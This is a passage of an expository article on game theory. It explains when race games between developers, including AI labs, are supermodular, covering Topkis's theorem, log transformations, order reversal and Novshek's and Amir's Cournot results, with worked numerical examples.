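# Order reversal and log-concavity conditions that turn race games into supermodular games

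## What does it mean for two racers' efforts to be complements or substitutes?

A race game is a game-theoretic model in which two or more players each choose how much effort to put into reaching a goal, with a larger reward for whoever gets there first. Economists began building such models for patent races around 1980, and they now also use them for competition between AI developers. Efforts are strategic complements if one racer speeding up leads the other to speed up, and strategic substitutes if it leads the other to ease off. Much of what the models imply for policy depends on which of these holds. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced the two terms in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985) for firms that compete in several markets.

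The theory of supermodular games deals with the case of complements. Donald Topkis defined this class of games in 1979, and Xavier Vives brought it into the study of industry in the 1980s. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, then widened the class and proved many of its best-known results. Supermodular games are unusually easy to predict. Many race games seem to fall outside the class. Some do, but others only appear to because of how the modeller wrote them down, and telling the two apart takes some mathematics.

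### Two developers and their best responses

Two developers each choose an effort, such as a research budget or a share of computing power. Developer 1 chooses x and Developer 2 chooses y. Developer 1's payoff, u(x, y), is a single number that combines everything it cares about, including the prize, the cost and the risk. Its best response to y is the x that makes u largest with y held fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of efforts that are best responses to each other, so neither developer gains by changing only its own effort.

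Two small examples will serve throughout. The first adapts an arms race from Milgrom and Roberts, in which a player gains from its lead over the other and pays for its own effort. Let Developer 1's payoff be

20(x − y) − ½(x − y)² − x².

Each extra unit of lead is worth a little less than the one before, so catching up matters more than pulling further ahead. The best response is x = (20 + y)/3. In the second example, a Cournot duopoly, the developers build capacity and sell it into one market at a price of 30 − x − y. Developer 1 earns x(30 − x − y), so its best response is x = (30 − y)/2.

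In both games, each developer's equilibrium effort is 10. If a rule holds Developer 2's effort to 4, Developer 1 lowers its own to 8 in the arms race but raises it to 13 in the shared market.

The difference lies in the slope of the best response, and the slope has a simple formula. At an interior best response, one that does not sit at the lowest or highest possible effort, the first derivative ∂u/∂x is zero. If y rises by a small amount dy, that derivative moves by (∂²u/∂x∂y)dy. To bring it back to zero the developer must change x by some dx, which moves it by (∂²u/∂x²)dx. The two movements have to cancel, so

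dx/dy = −(∂²u/∂x∂y) / (∂²u/∂x²).

The denominator, the second own-derivative, is negative at an ordinary smooth peak, so the best response's slope has the same sign as the cross-partial. The cross-partial measures how the rival's effort changes the marginal gain from one's own. In the arms race, the cross-partial is 1 and the second own-derivative is −3, so the slope is 1/3. In the shared market, they are −1 and −2, so the slope is −1/2.

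### Increasing differences and Topkis's theorem

The slope formula needs smooth payoffs and a best response that moves without jumps. Race models often lack both, since a developer may do best either to drop out or to go flat out. Topkis's approach needs neither. A payoff has increasing differences if, for any two efforts with x″ > x′, the gain u(x″, y) − u(x′, y) never falls as y rises. For smooth payoffs this amounts to a cross-partial of at least zero everywhere. With one number per player, a game is supermodular if every player's payoff has increasing differences, and submodular if every player's payoff has decreasing differences. (When a player chooses several things at once, Milgrom and Roberts also require that those choices complement each other.)

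Topkis's monotonicity theorem then states that with increasing differences, a player's highest and lowest best responses never fall as the rival's action rises.

The proof starts by supposing that a developer's best response is a against a slow rival and a smaller effort, b, against a faster one. Against the slow rival, raising effort from b to a does not lower the developer's payoff, because a is best there. By increasing differences, the same step gains at least as much against the faster rival. But b is best against the faster rival, so the step must gain exactly zero in both cases, and a and b are both best responses to each rival. A best response can therefore appear to fall only when there is a tie, and a developer that always picks its highest best response, or always its lowest, never slows down when the rival speeds up. If the gain from higher effort strictly rises with the rival's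 effort, such ties cannot occur. Yildiz (2024) proves the general version in *Supermodular Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, where actions can have several dimensions and the set of feasible actions can also shift.

### Payoffs on a log scale, and single crossing

A racer's best response depends only on how the payoffs of different actions rank, so any transformation that preserves the ranking, such as taking the logarithm of a positive payoff, leaves the best response unchanged. Increasing differences also depend on the size of the gains, so taking the logarithm can change whether a payoff has them.

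Suppose that against a slow rival a developer earns 10 by going slow and 15 by going fast, while against a fast rival it earns 4 by going slow and 7 by going fast. The gain from going fast falls from 5 to 3 when the rival speeds up, so the two efforts look like substitutes. But the proportional gain rises from a factor of 1.5 to 1.75, so the logarithm of the payoff has increasing differences. Going fast is the best response to either rival on both scales.

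For smooth payoffs the exact relation is

∂²(log u)/∂x∂y = (1/u)·∂²u/∂x∂y − (1/u²)·(∂u/∂x)(∂u/∂y).

In a race, the rival's effort usually lowers the developer's payoff, so ∂u/∂y is negative. The last term then raises the log cross-partial where more effort would increase the payoff (∂u/∂x > 0) and lowers it at efforts beyond the best response. At an interior best response, ∂u/∂x is zero, so the last term vanishes and the two cross-partials have the same sign. A log scale therefore cannot turn a falling best response into a rising one, and can only remove negative signs at efforts the developer would not choose.

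Taking logarithms of the payoffs is still very useful, because Topkis's theorem requires the cross effect between players' choices to have the right sign everywhere. Milgrom and Roberts cite Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model of firms racing for a patent, which is not supermodular in its original form but becomes so when the payoffs are replaced by their logarithms. They apply the same transformation to firms that compete on price with differentiated products. They note that linear demand is the only commonly studied form for which profits have increasing differences in prices, whereas log profits also have this property under logit and constant-elasticity demand.

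*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their capabilities under a shared risk of disaster. Until disaster strikes, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βA′), with α > β > 0. The cross-partial of this rate is −αβ·exp(αA − βA′), which is negative everywhere, while the cross-partial of its logarithm, αA − βA′, is zero. A rival's progress reduces both the firm's profit and the absolute gain from another unit of capability, but the proportional gain stays at α. So the profit formula does not by itself make one firm's best speed depend on the other's. That dependence has to come from the shared disaster risk and from how play unfolds over time, although α and β still help determine how high the risk must be before mutual restraint can be an equilibrium.

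The proof of Topkis's theorem uses increasing differences only to show that if a higher action does not lower a racer's payoff against a slow rival, it does not lower it against a fast rival either. The single-crossing property assumes only this, along with the requirement that a strict gain against a slow rival remains strict against a fast one. Taking logarithms, or applying any other increasing transformation to the payoff, preserves the sign of every gain and therefore preserves single crossing. So a payoff has the single-crossing property whenever its logarithm has increasing differences.

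Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, proved that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for best choices to move in one direction as a parameter, such as a rival's effort in a race, increases. The condition is necessary because they require the result to hold under every possible restriction on the available actions. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on: "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, show that much weaker conditions suffice for comparing two situations, such as one firm under two regimes.

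Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, point out that single crossing has no derivative test and that the sum of two payoffs with single crossing may not have it. Increasing differences are preserved when payoffs are added. This matters for races because a developer's payoff is often a prize term minus a cost term, so showing that the logarithm of the prize term has increasing differences does not show that the whole payoff has single crossing.

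### What a supermodular game guarantees

In the arms race above, suppose that no effort can exceed 20. A developer that expects its rival to choose 20 chooses 13.3, and any higher effort does worse than 13.3 whatever the rival does. Both developers can work this out, so each expects at most 13.3 from the other and chooses at most 11.1. Repeating this reasoning lowers the upper bound to 10.4, and so on. Starting from a rival effort of 0, the same reasoning gives lower bounds of 6.7, then 8.9, then 9.6. Both bounds converge to 10, the equilibrium effort.

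Milgrom and Roberts proved that this happens in every supermodular game, except that the two sequences may stop at different points. Each stopping point is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, so at least one such equilibrium always exists. Many other games have none, such as a penalty kick, where the kicker and the goalkeeper both need to be unpredictable. The two stopping points are the largest and smallest equilibria, and every action that survives repeated elimination of clearly inferior ones lies between them.

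The same bounds apply when players learn. Milgrom and Roberts consider players who, after some date, stick to actions that make sense against what their rivals have recently done. This covers most standard models of learning. Such players may cycle forever in general games, but in a supermodular game their play ends up between the smallest and largest equilibria, and if there is only one equilibrium, play converges to it. Milgrom and Roberts grant that in some games the bounds span the whole range of actions, so the result is of little help.

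In a supermodular game, if a parameter change raises some players' incentives to act and lowers no one's, the largest and smallest equilibria both rise or stay the same. Suppose the value of a first unit of lead in the arms race rises from 20 to 23 for both developers. Each would choose 11 if the rival stayed at 10, but because both respond, they settle at 11.5. If the value rises only for Developer 1, Developer 1 moves to about 11.1 and Developer 2 to about 10.4. In the shared market, by contrast, raising the base price from 30 to 33 for Developer 1 alone raises Developer 1's effort to 12 and lowers Developer 2's to 9.

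When each developer's payoff falls as its rivals' effort rises, every developer does at least as well in the equilibrium with the lowest efforts as in any other. To see why, compare a slower equilibrium with a faster one. In the slower one, a developer does at least as well as it would by switching alone to its effort in the faster one. If its rivals then switched too, that could only hurt it. The theory doesn't ensure that developers end up in the slowest equilibrium.

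### What one developer's restraint does to the other

The slope of the best response matters for policy because it determines how much a unilateral slowdown reduces total effort. In the arms race, the rule that cut Developer 2's effort from 10 to 4 reduced total effort from 20 to 12, because Developer 1 voluntarily cut its own effort by 2. In the shared market, total effort fell only to 17, because Developer 1 raised its effort by 3, half the size of Developer 2's cut.

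The common worry that a rival will press ahead if one firm slows down does not settle whether their efforts are complements or substitutes. If the rival keeps its old speed, its best response is flat and the efforts are neither in any interesting sense. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so restraint by one side does not change the other's choice. The paper rejects that picture and holds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which presumes a rising best response. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) makes this dependence more explicit by modeling two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. A firm continues whatever its rival does if the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing, but if the risk is high, it wants to stop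 if and only if its rival stops too.

In some models, whether efforts are complements or substitutes depends on the size of the prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), several labs race for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out every lab's stake. A lab's payoff is its chance of survival, times a discount for late arrival, times Πp + B, where Π is the prize, p is the probability of winning it, and B is the value the lab keeps either way. The logarithm of this payoff splits into three terms, and only log(Πp + B) makes one lab's incentive depend on a rival's speed. A faster rival lowers p, so a given improvement in p raises Πp + B by a larger proportion. With more than two labs, a faster rival also shrinks the improvement in p that a lab gets from speeding up.

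The response depends on the balance between these effects. Near an equilibrium in which N identical labs choose the same speed, one lab's restraint makes its rivals slow down if Π/B is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. For two labs the threshold is zero, so any prize makes the rival slow down. For three labs it is 3, and for four it is 8. Gan's baseline has three labs and an assumed ratio of exactly 3, which nobody has measured. Rivals there don't respond to a small act of restraint, but they slow down somewhat in response to a larger one.

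### Direction, scale and functional form

Apparent substitutability can be an artifact of direction, of scale or of functional form, and these have quite different consequences.

Whether two racers' efforts count as complements or substitutes depends partly on how the model orders their actions. In the shared market, we could measure Developer 2's choice as slowness, 20 − y, instead of y. With two players, this reversal changes the sign of both cross-partials, so the game becomes supermodular and all the guarantees above apply in the new order. The developers' behaviour doesn't change. If a rule holds y to 4, Developer 1 still expands to 13. Vives and Vravosinos treat the order of actions as the modeller's choice, but they warn that a modeller who can pick the order after seeing the equilibria can make most games fit the theory, and learns little by doing so.

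With scale, developers may never have been easing off in response to their rivals. Best responses can be non-decreasing even when the cross-partial of raw payoffs is negative, as in the exponential profit formula. The test is to take the logarithm of the developer's whole payoff, including costs and risks, and check the sign of its cross-partial. If it is at least zero everywhere, best responses never fall as the rival's effort rises. If it is negative at an interior best response, best responses fall for efforts nearby, because every smooth increasing rescaling with a positive slope keeps the sign at that point.

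Functional form is harder, because the modeller's choice of it changes the game. In the arms race the cross-partial is −B″(x − y), where B is the curve that turns a lead into a benefit. Milgrom and Roberts take B to be concave, and that assumption alone makes the efforts complements. But if a developer far behind gains almost nothing until it has nearly caught up, B is convex over that stretch and the cross-partial there is negative. A laggard whose best response lies there eases off when the leader speeds up. No relabelling or change of scale turns one curve into the other, so a modeller who picks B without data on its shape is also assuming whether restraint by the leader slows the laggard or speeds it up.

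## What does reversing one player's order achieve, and why only with two players?

Measuring Developer 2's choice as slowness turned the shared market into a supermodular game. The same reversal works in every two-player submodular game, and Vives and Vravosinos trace it to Vives (1990).

### The reversal

Suppose that both payoffs have decreasing differences, so each developer's gain from extra effort never grows as the other's effort rises. Leave Developer 1's effort x alone, and replace Developer 2's effort y by its slowness s = 20 − y, where 20 is the highest feasible effort. (The constant only keeps s from going negative, and s = −y would do as well.) Developer 1's payoff becomes v₁(x, s) = u₁(x, 20 − s). Differentiating with respect to s brings out a factor of −1, so

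∂²v₁/∂x∂s = −∂²u₁/∂x∂y ≥ 0.

The same factor appears in Developer 2's payoff, so its cross-partial also changes from negative to positive. In the shared market, both cross-partials go from −1 to 1. Developer 2's second own-derivative is multiplied by the factor twice, so it keeps its sign and any peak in the payoff is still a peak.

The argument also works without derivatives. A step up in Developer 1's effort x gains less against a fast rival than against a slow one, so it gains more as the rival's slowness s rises. Developer 2 gains less from speeding up when x is high, so slowing down becomes more favorable. If Developer 2 chooses several things at once, such as computing power and staff, we reverse them all together. The cross-partial between any two of them then changes sign twice, so choices that complemented each other still do.

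Reversing one player's order flips the sign of both players' cross-partials, so it helps only if both were negative. In a penalty kick, the kicker wants to mismatch the goalkeeper and the goalkeeper wants to match the kicker. One payoff therefore has decreasing differences and the other has increasing differences, and reversing either player's order only swaps which player has which. Some contests have the same problem because the cross-partial is positive for the leader and negative for the laggard.

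### Composing two falling best responses

Another proof that such games have an equilibrium does not reverse either player's order. Let r₁(y) be Developer 1's highest best response to y, and let r₂(x) be Developer 2's highest best response to x. Neither function ever increases. If Developer 2 responds to x and Developer 1 then responds to that, Developer 1 chooses R(x) = r₁(r₂(x)). When x goes up, r₂(x) goes down or stays the same, so R(x) goes up or stays the same.

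A rising function R from the interval [0, 20] to itself must have a point where R(x) = x, even if it jumps. To find one, collect all the efforts x for which R(x) ≥ x. The collection includes 0. Let m be the smallest number that is at least as large as every effort in the collection. Every x in the collection satisfies x ≤ R(x) ≤ R(m), so R(m) ≥ m by the definition of m. Applying R to both sides gives R(R(m)) ≥ R(m), so R(m) is also in the collection and R(m) ≤ m. Hence R(m) = m. The efforts m and r₂(m) are best responses to each other, so they form an equilibrium. In the shared market, R(x) = 7.5 + x/4, and the only point where R(x) = x is 10.

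Neither argument here requires payoffs to have a single peak, which the usual existence proofs assume so that best responses do not jump. Milgrom and Roberts note that order reversal therefore applies to Cournot duopolies with any continuous cost function, provided more output from one firm lowers the other's marginal revenue.

### Two extreme equilibria

After reversal, every theorem about supermodular games applies, but "largest" and "smallest" change meaning. The largest equilibrium in the new order has the highest speed for Developer 1 and the lowest for Developer 2, while the smallest has the lowest speed for Developer 1 and the highest for Developer 2.

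The shared market has only one equilibrium, so the largest and smallest equilibria coincide, and developers can reach it by reasoning about what a sensible rival would do. A developer never gains by building more than 15, its best response to a rival that builds nothing, or less than 5, its best response to a rival that builds 20. Knowing this, each developer stays between 7.5 and 12.5. Repeating the reasoning narrows the range to between 8.75 and 11.25, and further rounds bring it closer to the equilibrium, where each builds 10.

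The extreme equilibria differ if the rival's effort does more damage. Suppose Developer 1 earns x(10 − x − 3y) and Developer 2 earns y(10 − y − 3x), where x and y are their efforts. Developer 1's best response is (10 − 3y)/2, or zero if that is negative, and Developer 2's has the same form. The three equilibria are (5, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 5). Developer 1 earns 25 in the first, 4 in the second and nothing in the third, and Developer 2 ranks them in the opposite order.

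Milgrom and Roberts prove that this conflict is general when each player's effort hurts the other. With complements, every developer does best in the slowest equilibrium, because its rivals are slowest there. Here too, each developer does best in the equilibrium where its rival is slowest, but Developer 2 is slowest in the equilibrium where Developer 1 is fastest. That equilibrium is therefore best for Developer 1 and worst for Developer 2.

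If each player benefits from the other's effort, each prefers the equilibrium in which the other does the work. Milgrom and Roberts show this with a simplified version of a 1989 model of oil exploration by Ken Hendricks and Dan Kovenock, one of the early uses of order reversal. Two firms own neighbouring tracts that either both hold oil or both do not. Each has a private geological report and can drill at once or wait. If only one drills, the other sees the result and can avoid drilling a dry well.

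Let v be the value of the oil, c the cost of drilling, and δ the discount factor for one period. If the other firm waits, the game ends, so drilling now gains v − c over waiting. If the other firm drills, waiting is worth δ·max(0, v − c), so the gain from drilling now is smaller by that amount. This holds for every value of the oil and every pair of reports, so it also holds on average, however closely the two reports agree. The payoffs therefore have decreasing differences, and Milgrom and Roberts order the two firms' strategies oppositely, counting more drilling as higher for one firm and less drilling as higher for the other. The game can have several equilibria, and each firm does best in the one where the other firm drills early most often.

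### Shocks that raise both players' incentives

Reversing one player's order changes neither the payoffs nor the best responses, and it doesn't settle how the equilibria move when a change gives both players more reason to speed up. In a supermodular game, a change that raises every player's incentive to choose a higher action also raises the largest and smallest equilibria. Cheaper computing power, for example, might raise both developers' incentive to speed up. But in the reversed order, a higher action for Developer 2 means going slower, so the same change raises Developer 1's incentive to choose a higher action and lowers Developer 2's. The theorem requires both incentives to move in the same direction, so it doesn't apply.

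Suppose that developer i earns (aᵢ − xᵢ − 0.5xⱼ)xᵢ, where j is the rival and aᵢ measures how strong i's incentive is. The best response is xᵢ = (aᵢ − 0.5xⱼ)/2, and solving the two equations together gives

x₁ = (2a₁ − 0.5a₂)/3.75 and x₂ = (2a₂ − 0.5a₁)/3.75.

With a₁ = a₂ = 10, each developer chooses an effort of 4. If a₁ rises to 13 and a₂ to 10.5, Developer 1's effort rises to 5.53, but Developer 2's falls to 3.87 even though its own incentive has risen. In this example, Developer 2's effort rises only if its incentive increases by more than a quarter as much as Developer 1's. If both incentives had risen to 13, both efforts would have risen to 5.2, but that result depends on these particular numbers and does not follow from the order reversal.

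The theorem does cover changes that push the two developers in opposite directions. If a₁ rises to 13 and a₂ falls to 9, perhaps because one developer receives a subsidy and the other faces an export control, Developer 1's effort moves to 5.73 and Developer 2's to 3.07. The theorem also covers an increase in one developer's incentive alone, which can raise that developer's effort and lower the rival's, but not the reverse.

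Even then, the guarantee covers only the extreme equilibria. In the example with three equilibria, if the 10 in Developer 1's payoff rises to 11, Developer 1's effort at the equal equilibrium falls from 2 to 1.6 and Developer 2's rises to 2.6, so the stronger incentive slows Developer 1. Vives and Vravosinos cite a 2002 result by Federico Echenique that equilibria that move against the incentive in this way are unstable. In the original example, if Developer 1's effort drifts from 2 to 2.2, Developer 2's best response is 1.7, to which Developer 1's best response is 2.45, and their efforts keep moving apart until Developer 2 drops out.

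### Three rivals

With three developers, each a substitute for the other two, reversal fails. Give each developer a sign, +1 if we keep its usual order and −1 if we reverse it. The cross-partial between two developers is then multiplied by the product of their signs. To turn three negative cross-partials positive, all three products must be −1:

σ₁σ₂ = σ₂σ₃ = σ₁σ₃ = −1.

Multiplying the three gives (σ₁σ₂σ₃)² = −1, which is impossible because a square cannot be negative. More simply, there are only two directions, so at least two of the three developers must share one, and their efforts remain substitutes.

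The proof by composition also fails with three developers. If all three respond to one another simultaneously, and then respond again, this double response is an increasing map, so it leaves some efforts unchanged. But the developers may return to those efforts every second round without ever settling. With two players, any x satisfying r₁(r₂(x)) = x gives a pair of mutual best responses, x and r₂(x).

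A submodular game with three players may have no equilibrium unless players randomise. Suppose that developers A, B and C can each go fast or slow, and that A wants only to do the opposite of B, B the opposite of C, and C the opposite of A. Each payoff has decreasing differences, so the game is submodular. If A goes fast, C goes slow, so B goes fast, and A should then go slow. If A goes slow, the same reasoning shows that A should go fast. No combination of fast and slow is therefore stable.

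With a third firm, the shared market still has an equilibrium, but the firms may no longer reach it by repeatedly responding to each other's choices. Each firm's best response is half of 30 minus its rivals' total, and in the only equilibrium each builds 7.5. If all three start at zero and respond in each round to the others' previous choices, they all go to 15, then back to zero, then to 15 again, and so on forever. Two firms doing the same go to 15, 7.5, 11.25 and about 9.4, and converge to 10.

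Learning of this kind cannot cycle in a supermodular game with a single equilibrium, so this cycle means that no ordering of the efforts, reversed or otherwise, can make the three-firm market supermodular. *On Cournot Markets* (Benallou, Danau and Ziad, 2012) notes that Cournot games with at least three firms are in general not supermodular.

Suppose each player's payoff depends only on its own effort and its rivals' total effort. Vives and Vravosinos report that an equilibrium then exists with any number of players, if every best response falls as that total rises and has no gaps of certain kinds. The equilibrium is unique if every best response falls by less than one unit for each extra unit of the total. The three-firm market has a unique equilibrium because the slope of its best responses is −1/2.

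With three players, it is also harder to tell whether one player's push will raise or lower a rival's effort. Suppose that Developers 1 and 3 both compete closely with Developer 2 but only weakly with each other. Each developer's payoff is its own effort times (10 − its own effort − its rivals' efforts), where a close rival's effort counts in full and a distant rival's is multiplied by 0.2. Their equilibrium efforts are about 4.17, 0.83 and 4.17. If the 10 rises to 11 for Developer 1 alone, the efforts become 4.86, 0.42 and 4.31. Developer 3 speeds up when Developer 1 does, even though each developer's best response falls as either rival's effort rises. Developer 1's push gives Developer 3 a small direct reason to ease off, but it also makes Developer 2 cut back, which has a larger effect on Developer 3.

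### Two blocs

Order reversal can also work with three or more players if they form two blocs, with complements inside each bloc and substitutes between them. Reversing the order of every player in one bloc then makes the game supermodular. Within that bloc, each cross-partial changes sign twice and stays positive. Between the blocs, each changes sign once and becomes positive.

Two alliances of two developers each might look like this if allies share results. Let each developer earn its own effort times

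10 − (its own effort) + ½(its ally's effort) − ½(the other bloc's total effort).

All four developers choose 4. If the 10 rises to 13 for one developer, its choice rises to 6.4, its ally's rises to 5.2, and both rivals' choices fall to 2.8. Order reversal guarantees the direction of all these changes.

Order reversal works only if the players split into two blocs, with efforts that are complements within each bloc and substitutes between them. To see why, picture a graph in which each player is a dot, a plus line joins two players whose efforts are complements, and a minus line joins two whose efforts are substitutes. Starting from any player with its usual order, we work outwards, giving each neighbour the same direction across a plus line and the opposite direction across a minus line. This fails exactly when some loop contains an odd number of minus lines, because following that loop back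 to a player gives it the opposite direction from the one it already has. If there is no such loop, the directions divide the players into the two blocs. Frank Harary, a graph theorist, proved this equivalence in 1953 and called such graphs balanced.

Order reversal fails for three mutual rivals, who form a loop with three minus lines, and for the ring of three developers. It works for a ring of four, because developers around the ring can alternate between fast and slow. It fails for four developers who all compete with one another, since any three of them form a loop with three minus lines, but it works for two allied developers facing a common rival.

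The rule requires each line between two players to have one sign, the same in both players' payoffs and at every level of effort, which is a demanding condition in a race. Where it holds, whether the theory applies depends on who competes with whom. The theory may apply to a model of two national blocs, but it does not apply to a model of three independent labs with the same payoffs between rivals.

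### Identical firms with unequal efforts

If a symmetric game is strictly supermodular and each player chooses one number, identical players always choose the same effort in equilibrium. If one chose 7 and the other 2, then 7 would be a best response to 2 and 2 a best response to 7, which cannot happen when best responses rise with the other player's effort. It can happen when efforts are substitutes, and reversing one player's order does not rule it out, because one player then chooses speed and the other slowness, so the game is no longer symmetric. The two extreme equilibria are still mirror images. Either they coincide and both players choose the same effort, or each player leads in one of them.

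In *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles, and Research Joint Ventures* (2000), Rabah Amir and John Wooders study two identical firms that do research to cut their production costs and then compete in a market. Know-how can leak only from the firm that did more research to the firm that did less. Equal research efforts are never an equilibrium, so one firm always becomes an innovator and the other an imitator, and they end up with different sizes.

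A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows why. Let x be the cost reduction that Firm 1 achieves by its own research, at a cost of 5x², and y the reduction that Firm 2 achieves. With probability ½, the larger reduction leaks to the other firm. A firm that enters the market with a reduction of a, against a rival with b, earns (13 + 2a − b)², which is the Cournot profit under linear demand in suitable units. After a leak, both firms have the larger reduction. Firm 1's payoff is therefore

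½(13 + x)² + ½(13 + 2x − y)² − 5x² if x ≥ y,

½(13 + y)² + ½(13 + 2x − y)² − 5x² if x ≤ y.

Firm 1's marginal gain from research is (13 + x) + 2(13 + 2x − y) − 10x when it leads and 2(13 + 2x − y) − 10x when it trails. The first term is missing in the second case because Firm 1's research is wasted if Firm 2's better result leaks. The marginal gain falls steadily as y rises, and drops by a further 13 + x when Firm 2 overtakes. The payoff therefore has decreasing differences over the whole range, so order reversal guarantees an equilibrium.

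The two firms cannot exert equal effort in that equilibrium. If both are at 4, Firm 1 gains at a rate of 11 by doing slightly more and at a rate of 6 by doing slightly less, so its payoff is at a local minimum. A common effort z is an equilibrium only if neither change raises a firm's payoff. Ruling out a gain from doing more requires z to be at least 5.6, and ruling out a gain from doing less requires z to be at most 3.25, so no z satisfies both. The only equilibria have one firm at 7 and the other at 2. A firm's best response is 6 or more when its rival's effort is below about 4.4 and drops to 2.9 or less when the rival's effort is higher, so it never equals the rival's effort.

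Reversing one player's order is useful when payoffs have a valley, because the standard proofs that an equilibrium exists fail there. Amir and Wooders present their use of submodularity as a contribution to method in its own right.

Which role is better depends on how likely the leak is. In the example, the leader earns 267.5 and the laggard 230. If the leak were certain, the leader would do 3.25 units of research and the laggard none. They would earn about 211 and 264, so each firm would rather follow, as in the oil game. Reversal applies in both cases, but it does not determine which firm leads. A companion paper, *Effects of One-Way Spillovers on Market Shares, Industry Price, Welfare* (1999), examines how the firms' shares of research and of the market vary with the leak and the cost of research. It also finds that a joint laboratory always benefits consumers but raises profits only under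 further assumptions.

*Symmetry-breaking in two-player games via strategic substitutes and diagonal nonconcavity* (Amir, Garcia and Knauff, 2010) extends the result to two general classes of symmetric two-player games in which the players choose different actions in every equilibrium without randomising. Both classes combine some form of substitutability with payoffs that are not concave. In the leak example, the valley at equal efforts rules out a symmetric equilibrium, and substitutability ensures that an equilibrium exists. Knauff's doctoral thesis, *Strategic complementarity and endogenous heterogeneity in oligopolistic markets* (2006), also gives conditions for games in which the actions are substitutes, or complements, over only part of the range.

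The leak example also has an equilibrium in which both firms randomise over efforts in the same way. Vives and Vravosinos cite a 2004 result by Echenique and Aaron Edlin that in strictly supermodular games, equilibria in which at least two players randomise are unstable under a broad class of learning rules. Reversing one firm's order makes the leak example strictly supermodular, so firms that follow such rules should not be expected to stay at this equilibrium.

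## How does the curvature of demand decide the sign in Amir's Cournot results?

The shared market has decreasing differences everywhere because its price falls in a straight line. If the price follows a curve instead, decreasing differences can fail, and order reversal may then no longer work. Economists have studied this most closely for Cournot competition, which Augustin Cournot described in 1838. It generalizes the shared market to any number of firms and any falling price curve.

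Let x be one firm's output, y the combined output of its rivals, and Z = x + y the total. The price P(Z) falls as Z rises, and the firm's cost C(x) depends only on its own output. The firm earns

xP(x + y) − C(x).

A race has a similar structure if we read P as the reward that each unit of effort brings, which shrinks as total effort grows. (For the lottery contest the match is exact, as the next section shows.)

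### Novshek's condition

One more unit of output brings in the price P(Z) but also lowers the price of the x units the firm already sells, so marginal revenue is P(Z) + xP′(Z). If a rival adds a unit, marginal revenue changes by

P′(Z) + xP″(Z).

This is the cross-partial of the firm's profit, because the firm's cost does not depend on y. The first term is negative, since the rival's unit lowers the price at which the firm could sell one more. The second term depends on curvature. If the price curve flattens as output grows, P″ is positive, and the firm's own expansion lowers the price less once the rival has expanded. This effect is larger for a firm that sells more.

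For a given total, the expression is a straight line in x, so it is largest either at x = 0, where it equals P′, or at x = Z, where it equals P′ + ZP″. The first is negative anyway. The cross-partial is therefore at most zero for every possible division of output if and only if

P′(Z) + ZP″(Z) ≤ 0.

Novshek (1984) showed in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium* that under this condition best responses never rise, for any firm costs that do not fall with output. Any straight or concave price curve satisfies the condition. For example, with P = 30 − Z, the left-hand side is −1 everywhere.

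Novshek then proved that an equilibrium exists for any number of firms, which order reversal cannot show. For each total output Q, the proof finds each firm output that is a best response to the rest of Q. In the shared market there is only one, 30 − Q. At Q = 30 this is zero for every firm, so the firms' outputs add up to far less than Q. As Q falls, their sum rises, and with three firms it equals Q at 22.5, where each firm produces 7.5. Most of the work in the general proof is handling best responses that jump.

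Novshek also gave an example in which the condition fails and the firms have no equilibrium unless they randomise. The price is 2 − Z until total output reaches 0.99. It then stays almost flat, slightly above 1, until total output is about 5.26, where it collapses. Firm 1 has a unit cost of about 1.10 and Firm 2 of about 0.95. If Firm 1 produces nothing, Firm 2 produces 0.52 and sells at a high price. Firm 1's best response is then to produce 0.19. That lowers Firm 2's profit from selling a small quantity at a high price, so Firm 2 now prefers to sell about 5.1 units at a thin margin. The price drops to about 1, below Firm 1's cost, so Firm 1 leaves, and Firm 2 goes back to 0.52.

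Because the price curve flattens, Firm 2's best response jumps up when Firm 1 expands, while Firm 1's best response falls when Firm 2 expands. As in the penalty kick, reversing one firm's order would not make the game supermodular. Novshek proved that if the condition fails at an output that some firm might choose, there is a set of firms with ordinary costs for which no equilibrium exists.

### Log-concave demand

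*Cournot Oligopoly and the Theory of Supermodular Games* (Amir, 1996) generalised Novshek's result using the single-crossing property. In Amir's version it is enough for the price function to be log-concave, meaning that each extra unit of total output lowers the price by at least as large a percentage as the unit before it.

To see why this is enough, suppose that against a high rival output the firm does at least as well by raising its own output from x to x′. Producing more never costs less, so the step cannot lower revenue, and the ratio of new revenue to old,

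x′P(x′ + y) / xP(x + y),

is at least 1. Now let the rivals produce less. Log-concavity implies that the ratio is at least as large as before. The old revenue, xP(x + y), is also at least as large, because the price is higher. The gain in revenue equals the old revenue times the ratio minus 1, so it is at least as large too. The extra cost has not changed, so the step still pays.

If a larger output raises a firm's profit when rivals produce a lot, it therefore also does so when they produce little. This is single crossing with the rivals' output measured in reverse, so a firm's best response never rises as its rivals produce more. The only assumption about costs is that they do not fall with output, so they may include a fixed cost, jumps or economies of scale.

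If each firm in the shared market must pay a fixed cost of 64 to produce anything, its best response is still (30 − y)/2 as long as its rival produces no more than 14. If the rival produces more, the firm cannot recover the 64, and its best response drops from 8 to zero. There are then three equilibria: both firms produce 10, or either one produces 15 and the other stays out. By contrast, Amir proved that the equilibrium is unique when demand is log-concave and costs are convex, as Kamburova and Marinov (2019) report in *Cournot equilibrium in case of (-1)-concave price function*.

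The borderline case is P = exp(−Z). Its logarithm, −Z, is linear, so the price is log-concave, but not strictly. If production is free, a firm that produces x while its rivals produce y in total maximises x·exp(−x − y). Its best response is x = 1 for every y, because the rivals' output multiplies the firm's revenue by the same factor, exp(−y), at every x.

A unit cost of 0.1 makes the best response fall. The firm then chooses x so that

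(1 − x)·exp(−x − y) = 0.1.

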